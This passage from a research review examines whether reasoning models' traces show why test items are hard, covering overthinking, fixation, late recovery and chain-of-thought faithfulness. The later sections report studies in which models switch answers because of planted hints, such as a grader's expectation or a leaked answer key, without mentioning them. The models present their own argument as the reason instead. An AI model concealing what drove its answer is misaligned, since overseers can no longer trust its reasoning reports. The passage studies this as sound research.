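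Reasoning helps these three models a little on easy questions, although Aggarwal and colleagues describe it as overthinking that doesn't improve performance. Sonnet 4's error rate falls from 2.6% to 0.7%, and it couldn't fall much further because the questions were chosen for being easy. The gap on hard questions is also partly a result of selection, because the researchers chose tasks on which reasoning helps.

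The benchmark also defines the terms more loosely than the two formulas. Overthinking here means using many tokens on an easy question, whether or not they come after a correct answer, and underthinking means doing badly on a hard question because the model reasons too little. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) also starts from a definition based on output length. An evaluator can apply such definitions without reading a trace, but they don't identify a step or an idea that a new test item could target.

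Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, examined more closely what the extra text does. They gave models 21 kinds of grid puzzle and turned the open-weight models' traces into graphs. Each point in a graph is a claim, such as that a certain cell contains a 9, and arrows connect it to the claims it follows from. The puzzle software can check each claim. In solved puzzles, the researchers separated the claims that lead to the solution from those the model later derived from parts of it, which they count as verification.

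Longer traces tended to contain more verification relative to the reasoning behind the solution, with a correlation of 0.53. Length had almost no correlation (−0.05) with a measure of how tightly the reasoning concentrates on a few claims. The first correlation supports the claim that verification takes up a growing share of longer traces. It doesn't establish Berdoz and colleagues' stronger conclusion that extra tokens mainly go to verification, because much of the extra text could be something else. The graphs also contain mistakes. The researchers checked 200 of the inferences by hand and found that 75.5% were fully correct.

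### Switching in wrong answers

Wang, Liu and colleagues found that, on AIME 2024, reasoning models used on average 225% more tokens in wrong responses than in correct ones and switched thoughts 418% more often. The conventional models they tested showed no significant difference in length. Frequent switching could cause the wrong answers, but a model that can't solve a problem might also keep switching because nothing works.

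The underthinking score should help separate these explanations, since it counts only traces that contain a correct thought. The judges found one in more than 70% of the wrong responses, but some of these could be judging errors, since the judges approved about 18% of incorrect thoughts in the test. If these errors were independent, the judges would find at least one "correct" thought in about 70% of traces with six thoughts, all incorrect. Errors on the same problem probably tend to occur together, which would reduce the effect, but a trace can also contain far more than six thoughts, and one example in the study has 25.

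The scores vary a lot. DeepSeek-R1 scored 65.4% on the hardest problems of MATH, a set of competition questions, and 37.0% on AIME 2024. QwQ-32B-Preview was less accurate on both, but its score was lower on the MATH problems (58.2%) and higher on AIME 2024 (65.0%). Each model's score covers only the problems it got wrong, so two models' scores describe different sets of problems.

Interventions provide better evidence that models drop ideas too soon. Wang, Liu and colleagues made QwQ less likely to produce words that signal a change of approach, such as "alternatively", and its accuracy on difficult test sets rose without retraining. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SmartSwitch*, had a separate model rate each thought when the reasoning model abandoned it. If the rating was high, their software returned the reasoning model to that thought and told it to explore further. This raised the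 accuracy of QwQ-32B on AIME 2025 from 63.3% to 73.3%. Some of that gain may come from the rating model's outside information about which ideas are good.

*SmartSwitch* also measures underthinking without a judge, by counting the thoughts shorter than a fixed number of tokens, such as 100. The count is higher on harder problems and in wrong answers. However, it includes bad ideas that the model was right to drop quickly, and it tends to grow with trace length regardless of reasoning quality.

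### Does a longer trace mean a harder item?

Across different items, traces do tend to get longer as difficulty rises. In the puzzle study by Berdoz and colleagues, GPT-5 used about 4,200 tokens on the easiest level and 19,900 on the hardest, while its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7%. The other three models also wrote more and solved less as the puzzles got harder. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* reports that the length of a model's trace also predicts how long people take, both between kinds of task and between items of the same kind. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), the length of DeepSeek-R1's traces predicted how accurately people answered everyday reasoning questions, but the effect was small. Doubling the length went with a drop of about 2 percentage points in people's accuracy, assuming the analysis used the natural logarithm.

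In *Cognitive Episodes in LLM Reasoning Traces Enable Interpretable Human Item Difficulty Prediction*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used much more than length to predict how hard questions are for people. Their questions came from the SAT, Cambridge English exams and the US medical licensing exam. The difficulty ratings for the medical questions came from field tests with more than 300 students per question. The researchers had a reasoning model answer each question under four prompts, one plain and three asking for weak, medium or strong proficiency. A small classifier then gave every sentence in the reasoning traces one of the eight Schoenfeld labels, and it agreed with human labels on about 80% of a test sample.

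They calculated 83 numbers from the labelled traces. Three describe length, 16 describe how much text each label takes up, and 64 count how often one label follows another. They combined these with a numerical summary of the question's wording and trained a statistical model to predict difficulty. On the SAT questions, which they sorted into easy, medium and hard, this model did on average 8.1% better in relative terms than a language model fine-tuned to predict difficulty directly. That gain would raise a score of 60 to about 65. Harder items led to more calculation and more switching between kinds of work, as well as longer traces.

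This is useful for writing exams for people, and it suggests that a model's behavior in a trace is more informative about an item than the number of tokens. It doesn't show that the same patterns predict which items models fail. A reasoning model can answer most SAT questions correctly, including many that students find hard.

An item writer who picks questions on which a model overthinks may end up with easy ones. Chen and colleagues found that QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions per problem on the two easiest levels of MATH and 3.0 on the two hardest, even though it used more tokens on the harder problems. DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern. The extra tokens on hard problems came from longer solutions, while repeated answers were more common on easy ones.

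### Comparing attempts at the same item

Most of these studies compare traces from different items, and an item's difficulty affects both the length of the trace and the chance of a correct answer. Testing whether a long trace indicates trouble in a particular attempt requires comparing several attempts at the same item. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* with ten reasoning models, collecting 16 traces per question on 300 competition math problems and 198 graduate-level science questions. For most of the models, shorter traces were more often correct than longer ones on the same question.

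They also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet convert each trace into a graph of steps and mark the branches that the model had abandoned. The failed-step fraction is the share of steps in those branches, so a trace with 10 such steps out of 40 scores 0.25. This fraction predicted wrong answers better than length did for all ten models on both sets of questions. "Failed" means abandoned, whether or not the idea was sound. The six-step dinner trace that ended in 480 has no abandoned branches, so it would score 0 even though its answer is wrong.

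To test whether abandoned branches cause wrong answers, Feng and colleagues took 240 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They cut each trace off after an abandoned branch and had the model continue, then did the same with the branch deleted. Deleting the branch raised the share of correct continuations by about 8 to 14 percentage points. For DeepSeek-R1, deleting the last abandoned branch raised it from 9.7% to 23.8%. Replacing the branch with a short summary also helped, but less. Because all of these traces had ended in wrong answers, deleting almost any part of them might have helped somewhat, and the experiment did not check this by deleting an ordinary passage of the same length. Item writers could still test whether a question that leads models into a long detour stays harder for them even after they abandon it.

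Failed attempts are not always longer than successful ones on the same problem. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared people and models on the same problems. On visual puzzles, models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones on the same puzzle, while people took longer on successful attempts. On relational reasoning problems, successful attempts were longer for both. Compared with successful traces of similar length, failed model traces contained more hedging on the visual puzzles and more repetition on the relational problems.

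Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how badly comparisons across problems can mislead. The study uses AUROC, the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen successful attempt above a randomly chosen failed one, where 0.5 is chance. When researchers pool attempts at many problems, the result is

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems

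where λ is the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same problem. With one attempt per problem, λ is 0, and the result contains no information about how individual attempts at a problem differ. Bulut reconstructed a published method that predicts success from a model's internal activity during its first four tokens. It scored 0.849 on pooled attempts but 0.496 within problems, so it had detected which problems were hard and nothing about how the attempt was going. Trace length needs the same test before anyone treats it as evidence about a particular attempt.

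### Other reasons for a long trace

Models differ in how much they write. On the hardest puzzles, Kimi K2 averaged about 61,300 tokens and GPT-5 about 19,900, yet Kimi K2 solved fewer. Training can also change how length varies with difficulty. In *m2sv* (2026), a benchmark on matching maps to street-level photos, Gemini 3 Pro wrote more on items that people found harder. A small Qwen model that the researchers had trained on the task wrote about the same amount on every item, though the training had made it more accurate. An evaluator should therefore compare a trace with others from the same model and settings, but even then, length may not vary with difficulty.

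Some items require more work. Adding 200 numbers takes more text than adding 20, and a model may get both right every time. A long trace can also contain useful progress. Bulut had a small model, Ministral-3 3B, either continue its own long partial trace or start afresh, using the same total number of tokens. In all nine cases where the totals matched exactly, continuing succeeded more often. Extra text may also contribute nothing to the answer, but only a test of faithfulness could show that.

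Token limits also distort length. When many traces reach the limit, the hardest items all appear to have the same length, and a model that was on the right track appears to have failed. Bulut gave two small models fresh attempts at math problems with limits from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. On problems that a model had not solved almost at once, the share that Ministral-3 solved rose from 0% to 79% as the limit increased, while Gemma-4 E4B stayed at 10 to 12%. At the lowest limit, a reader might have looked for a reasoning error in Ministral-3's traces when most of those problems only required more tokens. Rerunning the failed items with a higher limit before writing new questions would reveal this.

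## Holding on to a wrong approach, and recovering late

Under the second premise, it is also a sign of difficulty when a model sticks with a wrong approach until its trace ends, or switches to a better one late. Both are harder to identify than length, because a reader has to judge what the model was trying to do and when it had reason to stop.

### What counts as fixation or late recovery

Fixation means keeping a wrong approach despite evidence against it in the trace. Suppose a model treats the dinner table as a row, gets 480, and then tests its method on four people. The row formula gives 12 seatings, but the model finds only 2 when it lists them by hand. It dismisses the mismatch by writing that small cases are often misleading, and answers 480. The ARC Prize Foundation has described similar cases, in which models held on to a wrong theory of a puzzle.

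The six-step dinner trace also ends in 480, but this is a plain error because nothing in the trace conflicts with its wrong list of neighbouring chairs. A gap in knowledge can look more like fixation. A model that doesn't know how to count rotations may keep returning to the row because it has no other method to try. An evaluator can check for such a gap by supplying the missing method and seeing whether the pass rate rises.

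A model may also apply a familiar template to a changed problem. Suppose the dinner item is changed so that the chairs are numbered and rotated seatings count as different. The answer becomes 432, but a model trained on many round-table problems may still answer 72. Here the evidence against the approach is in the question. If the numbered chairs never appear in the trace, the model may have overlooked them. If the model quotes the condition and divides by 6 anyway, it has overridden the condition, which is also fixation. Running the standard and changed versions side by side helps to identify a template, because a model using one will solve the first and give the same answer to the second.

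Late recovery means reaching the correct approach only after spending much of the trace on wrong ones. Software that searches for the first correct answer can also count a late guess as a recovery. After several failed counts, for example, a model might write 72 only because it is half of 144, a number it had already calculated. A model that has recovered should be able to use its method again, for instance to find the 3,600 seatings for eight people.

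Many studies report positions as a share of the trace, so how late a recovery appears also depends on how long the model continues afterwards. A model that first finds the right method at token 3,000 has recovered 75% of the way through if it stops at token 4,000, but 30% of the way through if it goes on checking until token 10,000.

### Puzzle solutions checked by a simulator

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, located right and wrong attempts inside a trace without relying on a reader's judgment. They used four puzzles in which a program can check every move:

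- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
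- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

The researchers made the puzzles harder by adding disks, checkers, people or blocks, and analysed 25 attempts per model at each size. They prompted the model to write out the full list of moves for every solution it considered. Software then found these lists in the trace, recorded how far through it each one appeared, and ran them in the simulator. They did this for one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

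Three patterns appeared as the puzzles grew. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On moderately hard puzzles, it explored wrong solutions first and reached correct ones mostly late in the trace. On the hardest puzzles, it found no correct solution, and Shojaee and colleagues report that it often fixated on an early wrong one. In Tower of Hanoi, the first pattern appeared with one to four disks and the third with eight or more. With five to seven disks, the solutions improved only slightly during the trace.

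The simulator gives good evidence for late recovery, because it shows that the early solutions were wrong and the later ones right. The evidence for the other two patterns is weaker, because the software counted each solution only once, at its first appearance. In one printed example, the model solves the two-disk Tower of Hanoi and then repeats the solution six times. The software would record one correct solution near the start, and any solution it recorded later would have to be different, and so more likely to be wrong. Counting this way exaggerates the decline in accuracy on easy puzzles.

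Dropping duplicates also hides the most direct sign of fixation. A trace in which the model returns to the same wrong solution ten times looks the same as one in which it writes that solution once and moves on.

As the puzzles grew, models wrote longer traces until they were close to failing completely, and then their traces became shorter, although most were well below the limit of 64,000 tokens. This complicates the account of fixation as wasted effort, because a model that writes less on a harder puzzle isn't spending all its remaining tokens on an early mistake. The drop was less severe in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the one model whose solutions the researchers located, so this complication may not apply to it.

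A reader of one printed River Crossing trace could mistake errors in checking a rule for persistence with a wrong approach. With two actors and two agents, the model rejects three workable openings as leaving an actor unprotected, although the actor's own agent is present each time. It later returns to one of these openings, breaks the protection rule on the third crossing, and calls the solution perfect. The trace is full of reversals, but the trouble is that the model can't reliably check the rule, so a question writer wouldn't find a tempting wrong approach in it.

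### Impossible puzzles and output limits

The study attracted wide press coverage and quick objections. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With N pairs and a k-person boat, the puzzle is solvable only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. The researchers had used a three-person boat with six or more pairs, and their scoring would have given zero to a model that correctly called the puzzle impossible. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles in a revised version, but replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 crossings.

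Lawsen also argued that models failed at Tower of Hanoi because the answers were too long to write out. One model had stopped partway and wrote that this was to keep the answer from getting too long. But at about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit, and most models failed before nine disks. Lawsen accepted this calculation and suggested that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. Shojaee and colleagues answered that the first wrong move usually comes long before the end. With eight disks, it typically came after 40 to 50 of the 255 moves. The answers contained illegal moves, so they weren't just correct answers cut short.

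A model with the right approach can still get a long list of moves wrong. Lawsen gives the arithmetic for this but rejects it as an account of what models do. If each token is right with probability p, a list of T tokens is right with probability p^T. At 99.9% accuracy per token, a model would complete the 2,550 tokens of an eight-disk solution only about 8% of the time. To test whether random word choices caused the failures, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes the randomness. It solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% under normal sampling. This is evidence against random slips, but it doesn't rule out a slip that the model makes every time.

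When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, nearly all the answers were right, though there were too few trials for a firm estimate. Shojaee and colleagues had already tried putting the solution method in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes as without it. The two results are compatible because the models know the method but can't carry it out reliably over hundreds of moves, so these failures aren't fixation on a wrong approach. The result for Checker Jumping is less clear, because that prompt described a trial-and-error search, which may itself be long.

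Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both objections in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, giving Gemini 2.5 Pro ten attempts at each puzzle. To avoid long outputs, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position reached so far. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Separate requests may also have made the model lose any plan it had made, so this doesn't completely isolate the effect of output length.

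In another version, two copies of the model took turns, and they struggled from four disks onwards. In most trials they made no illegal moves but moved disks back and forth without reaching the goal. The single model had done much better on the same puzzles, so the loop came from the two-model setup rather than from a tendency in the model to hold on to a wrong approach.

On solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across with a four-person boat, which takes up to 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. Difficulty depended much less on the number of people than on how few safe crossings the boat allowed.

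The failures on six or more pairs therefore don't count. The Tower of Hanoi failures at around eight disks still do, although they probably reflect unreliable execution more than a wrong approach. None of these replies re-examined where solutions appear in the trace, so the evidence for late recovery stands, but it comes from a single model released in early 2025.

### What follows an early error

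Researchers can look for the same patterns in competition math, where the problems are less regular but there is no simulator. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, studied traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They split each trace at its blank lines, had Gemini 3 Pro judge every segment, and had people check the judgments. A segment counted as invalid if it introduced an error that kept the model from the correct answer. They recorded a failure onset wherever an invalid segment followed a valid one.

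In more than 85% of cases, the error began in the first 30% of the trace, and 43.5% of the traces had exactly one invalid segment. After the error, the model typically continued with steps that made sense locally and fitted its mistaken premise. Zhu and colleagues call this an epistemic spiral.

Errors appear concentrated early partly because position was measured as a fraction of trace length. Wrong traces ran much longer than correct ones, and most of the extra length came after the error. A mistake in the 20th segment comes halfway through a trace of 40 segments but only 20% of the way through one of 100. A spiral also isn't necessarily fixation, because the labels record whether each segment is valid but not whether the model came across evidence against its premise and carried on regardless.

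To test whether the model could have avoided the error, the researchers generated several new continuations from the last valid segment. In more than 20% of the failed traces, at least one continuation reached the correct answer, so the model was able to solve those problems from that point. In the remaining traces, the model may have lacked the ability or may just have needed more attempts.

The model's entropy, which measures its uncertainty about the next token, also tended to rise sharply at the onset. An evaluator with access to the next-token probabilities could use these spikes to decide which steps to read first.

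*The Tell-Tale Trace* shows that failing traces can also be short. On satisfiable logic formulas, the researchers compared 105 pairs of traces in which Llama3-8B was wrong and Qwen3-14B was right on the same formula with the same prompt. The wrong traces were about half as long and began to settle on an answer 77% of the way through, compared with 90% for the correct ones. They mentioned about as many of the formula's conditions but kept repeating similar checks. Some of these differences may come from the two models' styles. When the researchers compared Llama3-8B with the larger Llama3-70B, the wrong traces were still more repetitive and less varied, but the other differences disappeared.

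On unsatisfiable formulas, the models looked for an assignment that worked when they should have split the problem into cases and found a contradiction in each. Llama3-70B's accuracy was 52.6% on satisfiable formulas of suitable difficulty and 15.9% on unsatisfiable ones. Prompting it to split into cases and look for contradictions raised its accuracy on a set of unsatisfiable problems from 13.3% to 85.0%.

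That looks like strong evidence that the model could follow the right procedure but didn't choose it, but the gain may have another explanation. The prompt also told the model to answer "satisfiable" only after checking a complete assignment, and the researchers scored only the final label on these problems, so a model that had merely become more reluctant to give that answer would also have improved. Running the same prompt on satisfiable formulas would show how much of the gain came from that reluctance.

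### Early and late reversals

A fixated model fails to notice its mistake and go back, so reversals should sometimes be a good sign. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) examined when reversals occur in 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of the 60 problems in AIME 2024 and 2025. The same model, with reasoning turned off, scored each line for how strongly it reconsiders earlier work. The figures below count lines that scored at least 20, 30 or 40, and the ranges show how the results vary across these thresholds.

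| | AIME 2024, correct | AIME 2024, wrong | AIME 2025, correct | AIME 2025, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 5,752 | 14,898 | 6,385 | 14,627 |
| Traces with at least one reversal | 93–96% | 99.8–99.9% | 94–96% | 99.8% |
| Median words before the first reversal | about 2,000 | about 3,000 | about 1,700 | about 2,500 |
| Lines in the last twentieth of the trace that are reversals | 4–5% | 21–25% | about 3% | 13–15% |
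| Clusters of reversals per trace | 1.8–1.9 | 4.7–4.8 | 2.1–2.3 | 4.4–4.5 |

A cluster is a group of at least two reversals, each starting within 500 words of the one before. Nearly all traces contain a reversal, so having one does little to distinguish wrong traces from correct ones. Correct traces usually have their first reversal earlier and few near the end, while wrong traces keep having them until late, often several in quick succession. Wrong traces were also longer and had more clusters in 11 other combinations of model and dataset, although the gap was smaller on graduate-level science questions.

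The finding about early reversals depends on measuring their position in words. On AIME 2024, 2,000 words is about 35% of the median correct trace, and 3,000 words is about 20% of the median wrong one. As a share of the trace, the first reversal therefore seems to come earlier in wrong traces. It is safer to conclude that an early reversal is compatible with success than that it is a sign of success.

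The late reversals still differ after the researchers adjust for length, but the difference could have other explanations. The main figures pool attempts at all the problems, so they may partly reflect which problems are hard, as Bulut showed for a different measure. A model that runs out of tokens may also stop in the middle of a reversal, whereas one that has found an answer usually ends by writing it up.

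Reversals also don't always predict failure better than length does. When Rezazadeh and Davoodi discarded every AIME 2024 trace longer than 10,000 words, 82.9% of the remaining traces were correct. A filter based on clusters of reversals discarded more traces, and 77.8% of the remaining ones were correct, which was still better than the 71.9% for a stricter limit of 8,000 words. Another weakness is that the labels come from the model under study, not from human readers.

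### Do changes of method help?

A model can reverse itself without changing its method, for example by redoing a sum. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for larger changes, sometimes called "aha moments", in which a model abandons one strategy for another. They collected more than a million traces from small models at many points during training. They used GPT-4o to label which traces contained a shift, and on math problems its labels agreed well with those of a majority of human labelers (Cohen's kappa of 0.79).

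Overall, about 6% of the traces contained a shift. Rush Hour, in the table below, is a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles out of the way on a crowded board.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, cryptic crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, math | 2.7% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
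| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 1.5% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, math | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.7% |

Across all of Qwen2.5-1.5B's traces, accuracy was 2.6% in traces with a shift and 16.4% in those without. That comparison is misleading because most of the shifts came from Rush Hour, where the model solved almost nothing with or without them. The math results are more informative. The same model's raw gap there was 18 percentage points, and it fell to about 8 when the researchers controlled for the problem and the sampling temperature. On crosswords, the corresponding estimate was positive but too uncertain to show a benefit.

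Even the smaller gap on math doesn't show that shifts do harm. As with frequent switching, the model may change method because its attempt is already failing. To test whether shifts do harm, an evaluator would have to stop traces just before a shift and compare continuations that change method with continuations that don't.

These results also may not apply to models that write longer traces. The detector required an explicit cue such as "wait" and assigned no shift when the judge was unsure, so it could miss changes that a careful reader would notice. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1, but they report shifts in at most 0.25% of its math traces in one part of the paper and 4.96% in another. Both figures are surprisingly low, because Wang, Liu and colleagues found that the model switched thoughts often, though a thought in their study could be a much smaller unit than a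 strategy.

Asking the model to reconsider worked better than waiting for it to do so unprompted. In a second run, the researchers added a sentence telling the model to reconsider and think step by step. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on math rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. About 50,600 attempts changed from wrong to right, but 23,500 changed from right to wrong. Accuracy on crosswords rose by only half a point. The model could therefore solve some math problems that it got wrong until it was told to reconsider. It may have been fixated on a wrong approach, or it may have made an ordinary error that a second look would catch.

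### Inserting a misleading passage

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, put 15 open-weight models on a wrong path and measured how often they recovered, whereas the studies above observed errors that models made on their own. They took a question that a model could solve, cut off the model's trace at one of five points, and inserted the opening fifth of the trace it had written for a different question. The model then continued, and a correct final answer counted as recovery.

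The 15 models recovered 74.9% of the time on average on math questions that all of them had solved in every attempt. The highest-scoring models were often not the best at recovering. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average score on the math benchmarks, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time.

Recovery was worst when the passage came at the start of the trace. When Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the original trace, which usually restates the question, average recovery rose above 83.5% for every model except LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B. This suggests that without that paragraph, many models were no longer answering the original question.

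The experiment therefore measures distraction more than fixation. The inserted passage belongs to another problem, so a model that notices this has good reason to ignore it. A tempting wrong approach to the right problem might be much harder to abandon. An evaluator could insert a passage that treats the dinner guests as sitting in a row, followed by the check on four people that contradicts it, and count how often the model still answers 480. Inserting an equally long but harmless passage into other traces would show how much of the effect comes from the interruption alone.

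Training affects recovery as well. Li and Goyal trained small models on correct traces from three different teachers. The models trained on AM-Thinking-32B's traces recovered less often than the others, although they did about as well on ordinary math problems. Further training with rewards for correct answers raised their recovery rate by 15 to 29 percentage points. Some of the persistence a reader sees in a trace may therefore come from how the model learned to reason, and a test item that exploits it may be easy for a model trained differently.

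Models can also fail to stick with a right approach. Li and Goyal gave ten of the models the beginning of a stronger model's reasoning on math problems that the ten had solved at most once in eight attempts. On the problems that were hard for all ten, no model solved more than 9.2%. Some of the passages already contained the correct answer, but models often rejected it and switched to a wrong approach. So when a failed trace has a sound idea early on, a reader can't assume that the model would have reached the answer by pursuing it a little longer.

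### What the patterns suggest to an item writer

None of these studies used the patterns it found to write new test questions, so the idea that the patterns would help with this is still a hypothesis. Fixation would suggest that something in the question makes a wrong approach attractive enough that the model keeps to it despite the evidence. A writer could build the same feature into a question on another subject and predict which wrong answer it will produce. If models repeatedly give that answer, the hypothesis gains support, but if their wrong answers are scattered, the original trace may have contained only an ordinary mistake.

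Late recovery would point to an item near the edge of the model's ability, which it solves only in some attempts. *The Tell-Tale Trace* deliberately selected formulas of this kind, keeping the difficulty levels at which a model was right 30 to 90% of the time. Making such an item slightly harder should lower the pass rate, if the writer changes whatever delayed the recovery. In River Crossing, that would mean removing a seat from the boat rather than adding passengers, since extra passengers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro little trouble.

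## Whether the trace reports what produced the answer

The third premise is that a trace reports what produced the answer. An evaluator may diagnose fixation because a model quotes a condition of the dinner item and then ignores it, but the diagnosis is useful only if the model reached its answer through the reasoning it wrote. Many researchers assume it did. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought also treat it as a way to interpret the model, and disputes that assumption.

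### Four properties that can come apart

A trace is complete if it contains every step the answer depended on. Its steps are valid if each follows from the question and the earlier steps, and influential if changing them changes how often the model reaches its answer. A trace gives the real reasons if it describes what led the model to its approach or answer. A trace can have one of these properties and lack another, as these invented examples show.

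| The trace is or does this | But not this | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Valid | The model treats the round table as a row, and its trace records every step it took, including the mistake. |
| Valid | Influential | The model remembers the answer 72 from its training data and then writes a correct derivation. It still answers 72 when an evaluator deletes the derivation. |
| Influential | Names the real reasons | The model numbers the chairs, which leads it to 480. It does so because the previous question in the prompt was about a queue, but the trace never mentions the queue. |
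| Names the real reasons | Complete | A leaked note gives the answer as 6 × 12. The trace states that the model is using the note and gives 72, without showing the multiplication. |

Faithfulness mainly means that the trace is complete and gives the real reasons for the answer. An item writer who wants to find the wrong step needs a trace whose steps influenced the answer. Working out which feature of the question caused the failure also requires the real reasons. Nobody can fully check whether a trace is complete, because researchers have no independent record of everything the model computed.

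### Planting a hint in the question

Researchers can test whether a trace includes the real reason for an answer by supplying that reason themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options, and select the cases where the model switches to that option. Then they check whether the trace mentions the hint.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a long trace isn't necessarily more faithful.

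Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions from MMLU and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Five of the six kinds of hint added text to the prompt, and these hints made a model switch to the suggested answer in 10,276 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that 69.7% of the traces from these attempts depended on the hint. The share ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A second method searched the traces for telltale phrases and sent only those without any to a panel of three other models. With this method, the overall share was 82.6%.

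| What the hint tells the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
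| Someone found this option through unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most on the professor. The phrase search accepted any trace that mentioned what the professor believed, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on that belief. Models probably mentioned the professor in nearly all of these traces but often presented their own argument as the reason for their answer. An item writer could make the same mistake as the phrase search by assuming that any condition mentioned in a trace affected the answer.

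The rates also depend on how the hints are worded. In Young's test, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints, nearly twice the Anthropic figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment may explain the gap. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that holds more widely, a model may use a question's wording to get the answer and rarely mention it in the trace.

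Some of the traces judged unfaithful may be faithful, because models sometimes change their answers without any hint. METR (2025), in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 GPQA questions with no hints. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second run had included hints pointing to the correct answers, a researcher could have mistaken these changes for the effect of hints that the model failed to mention. Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, which makes it less likely that a model would switch to the hinted answer by chance. But Young ran each question only once without a hint, so we can't tell how often the models would have switched anyway.

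*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises the more basic objection that treating every unmentioned hint as unfaithful assumes a model's internal computation could be written out cleanly as a series of steps. If it can't, every trace leaves something out, and a missing hint shows that the trace is incomplete, not that the rest is false. For an item writer, though, the missing part may be the one that matters. It is also unusually easy to find in these experiments, because the researchers know what they planted, whereas a reader of an ordinary failed trace doesn't know which feature of the question to look for.

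### Traces compared with visible answers

Evaluators who can't see a raw trace often read the explanation in the model's visible answer instead. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) compared traces with answers in 10,506 cases from the same experiment where a model had followed the hint. Young searched the trace and the answer separately for keywords such as "professor" or "grader".

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
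|---|---|
| Only in the trace | 55.4% |
| In both | 32.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

In one extreme case, GPT-OSS-120B's traces contained a keyword 93% of the time, but none of its 819 answers did. The gap was much smaller for Qwen3.5-27B, where a keyword appeared in the trace but not the answer in only 19.6% of cases.

The exact percentages are uncertain because the search misses paraphrases, such as a reference to someone who seems knowledgeable. It also counts words like "consistent", "source" and "pattern", which can appear in ordinary reasoning and are more likely to turn up in a long trace than in a short answer. But these problems are unlikely to explain a gap as large as GPT-OSS-120B's. An item writer who reads only the visible explanation would often miss an influence mentioned in the raw trace.

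### Adding a reason to the trace

Hints in a question test what a model reports about its input. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead put a reason for the answer into the trace itself, so they knew it was there. They asked three open-weight models 50 questions that called for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. One item, such as Einstein, almost always appeared in the answers to each question. They then began the model's trace with an instruction to leave that item out, and let the model continue.

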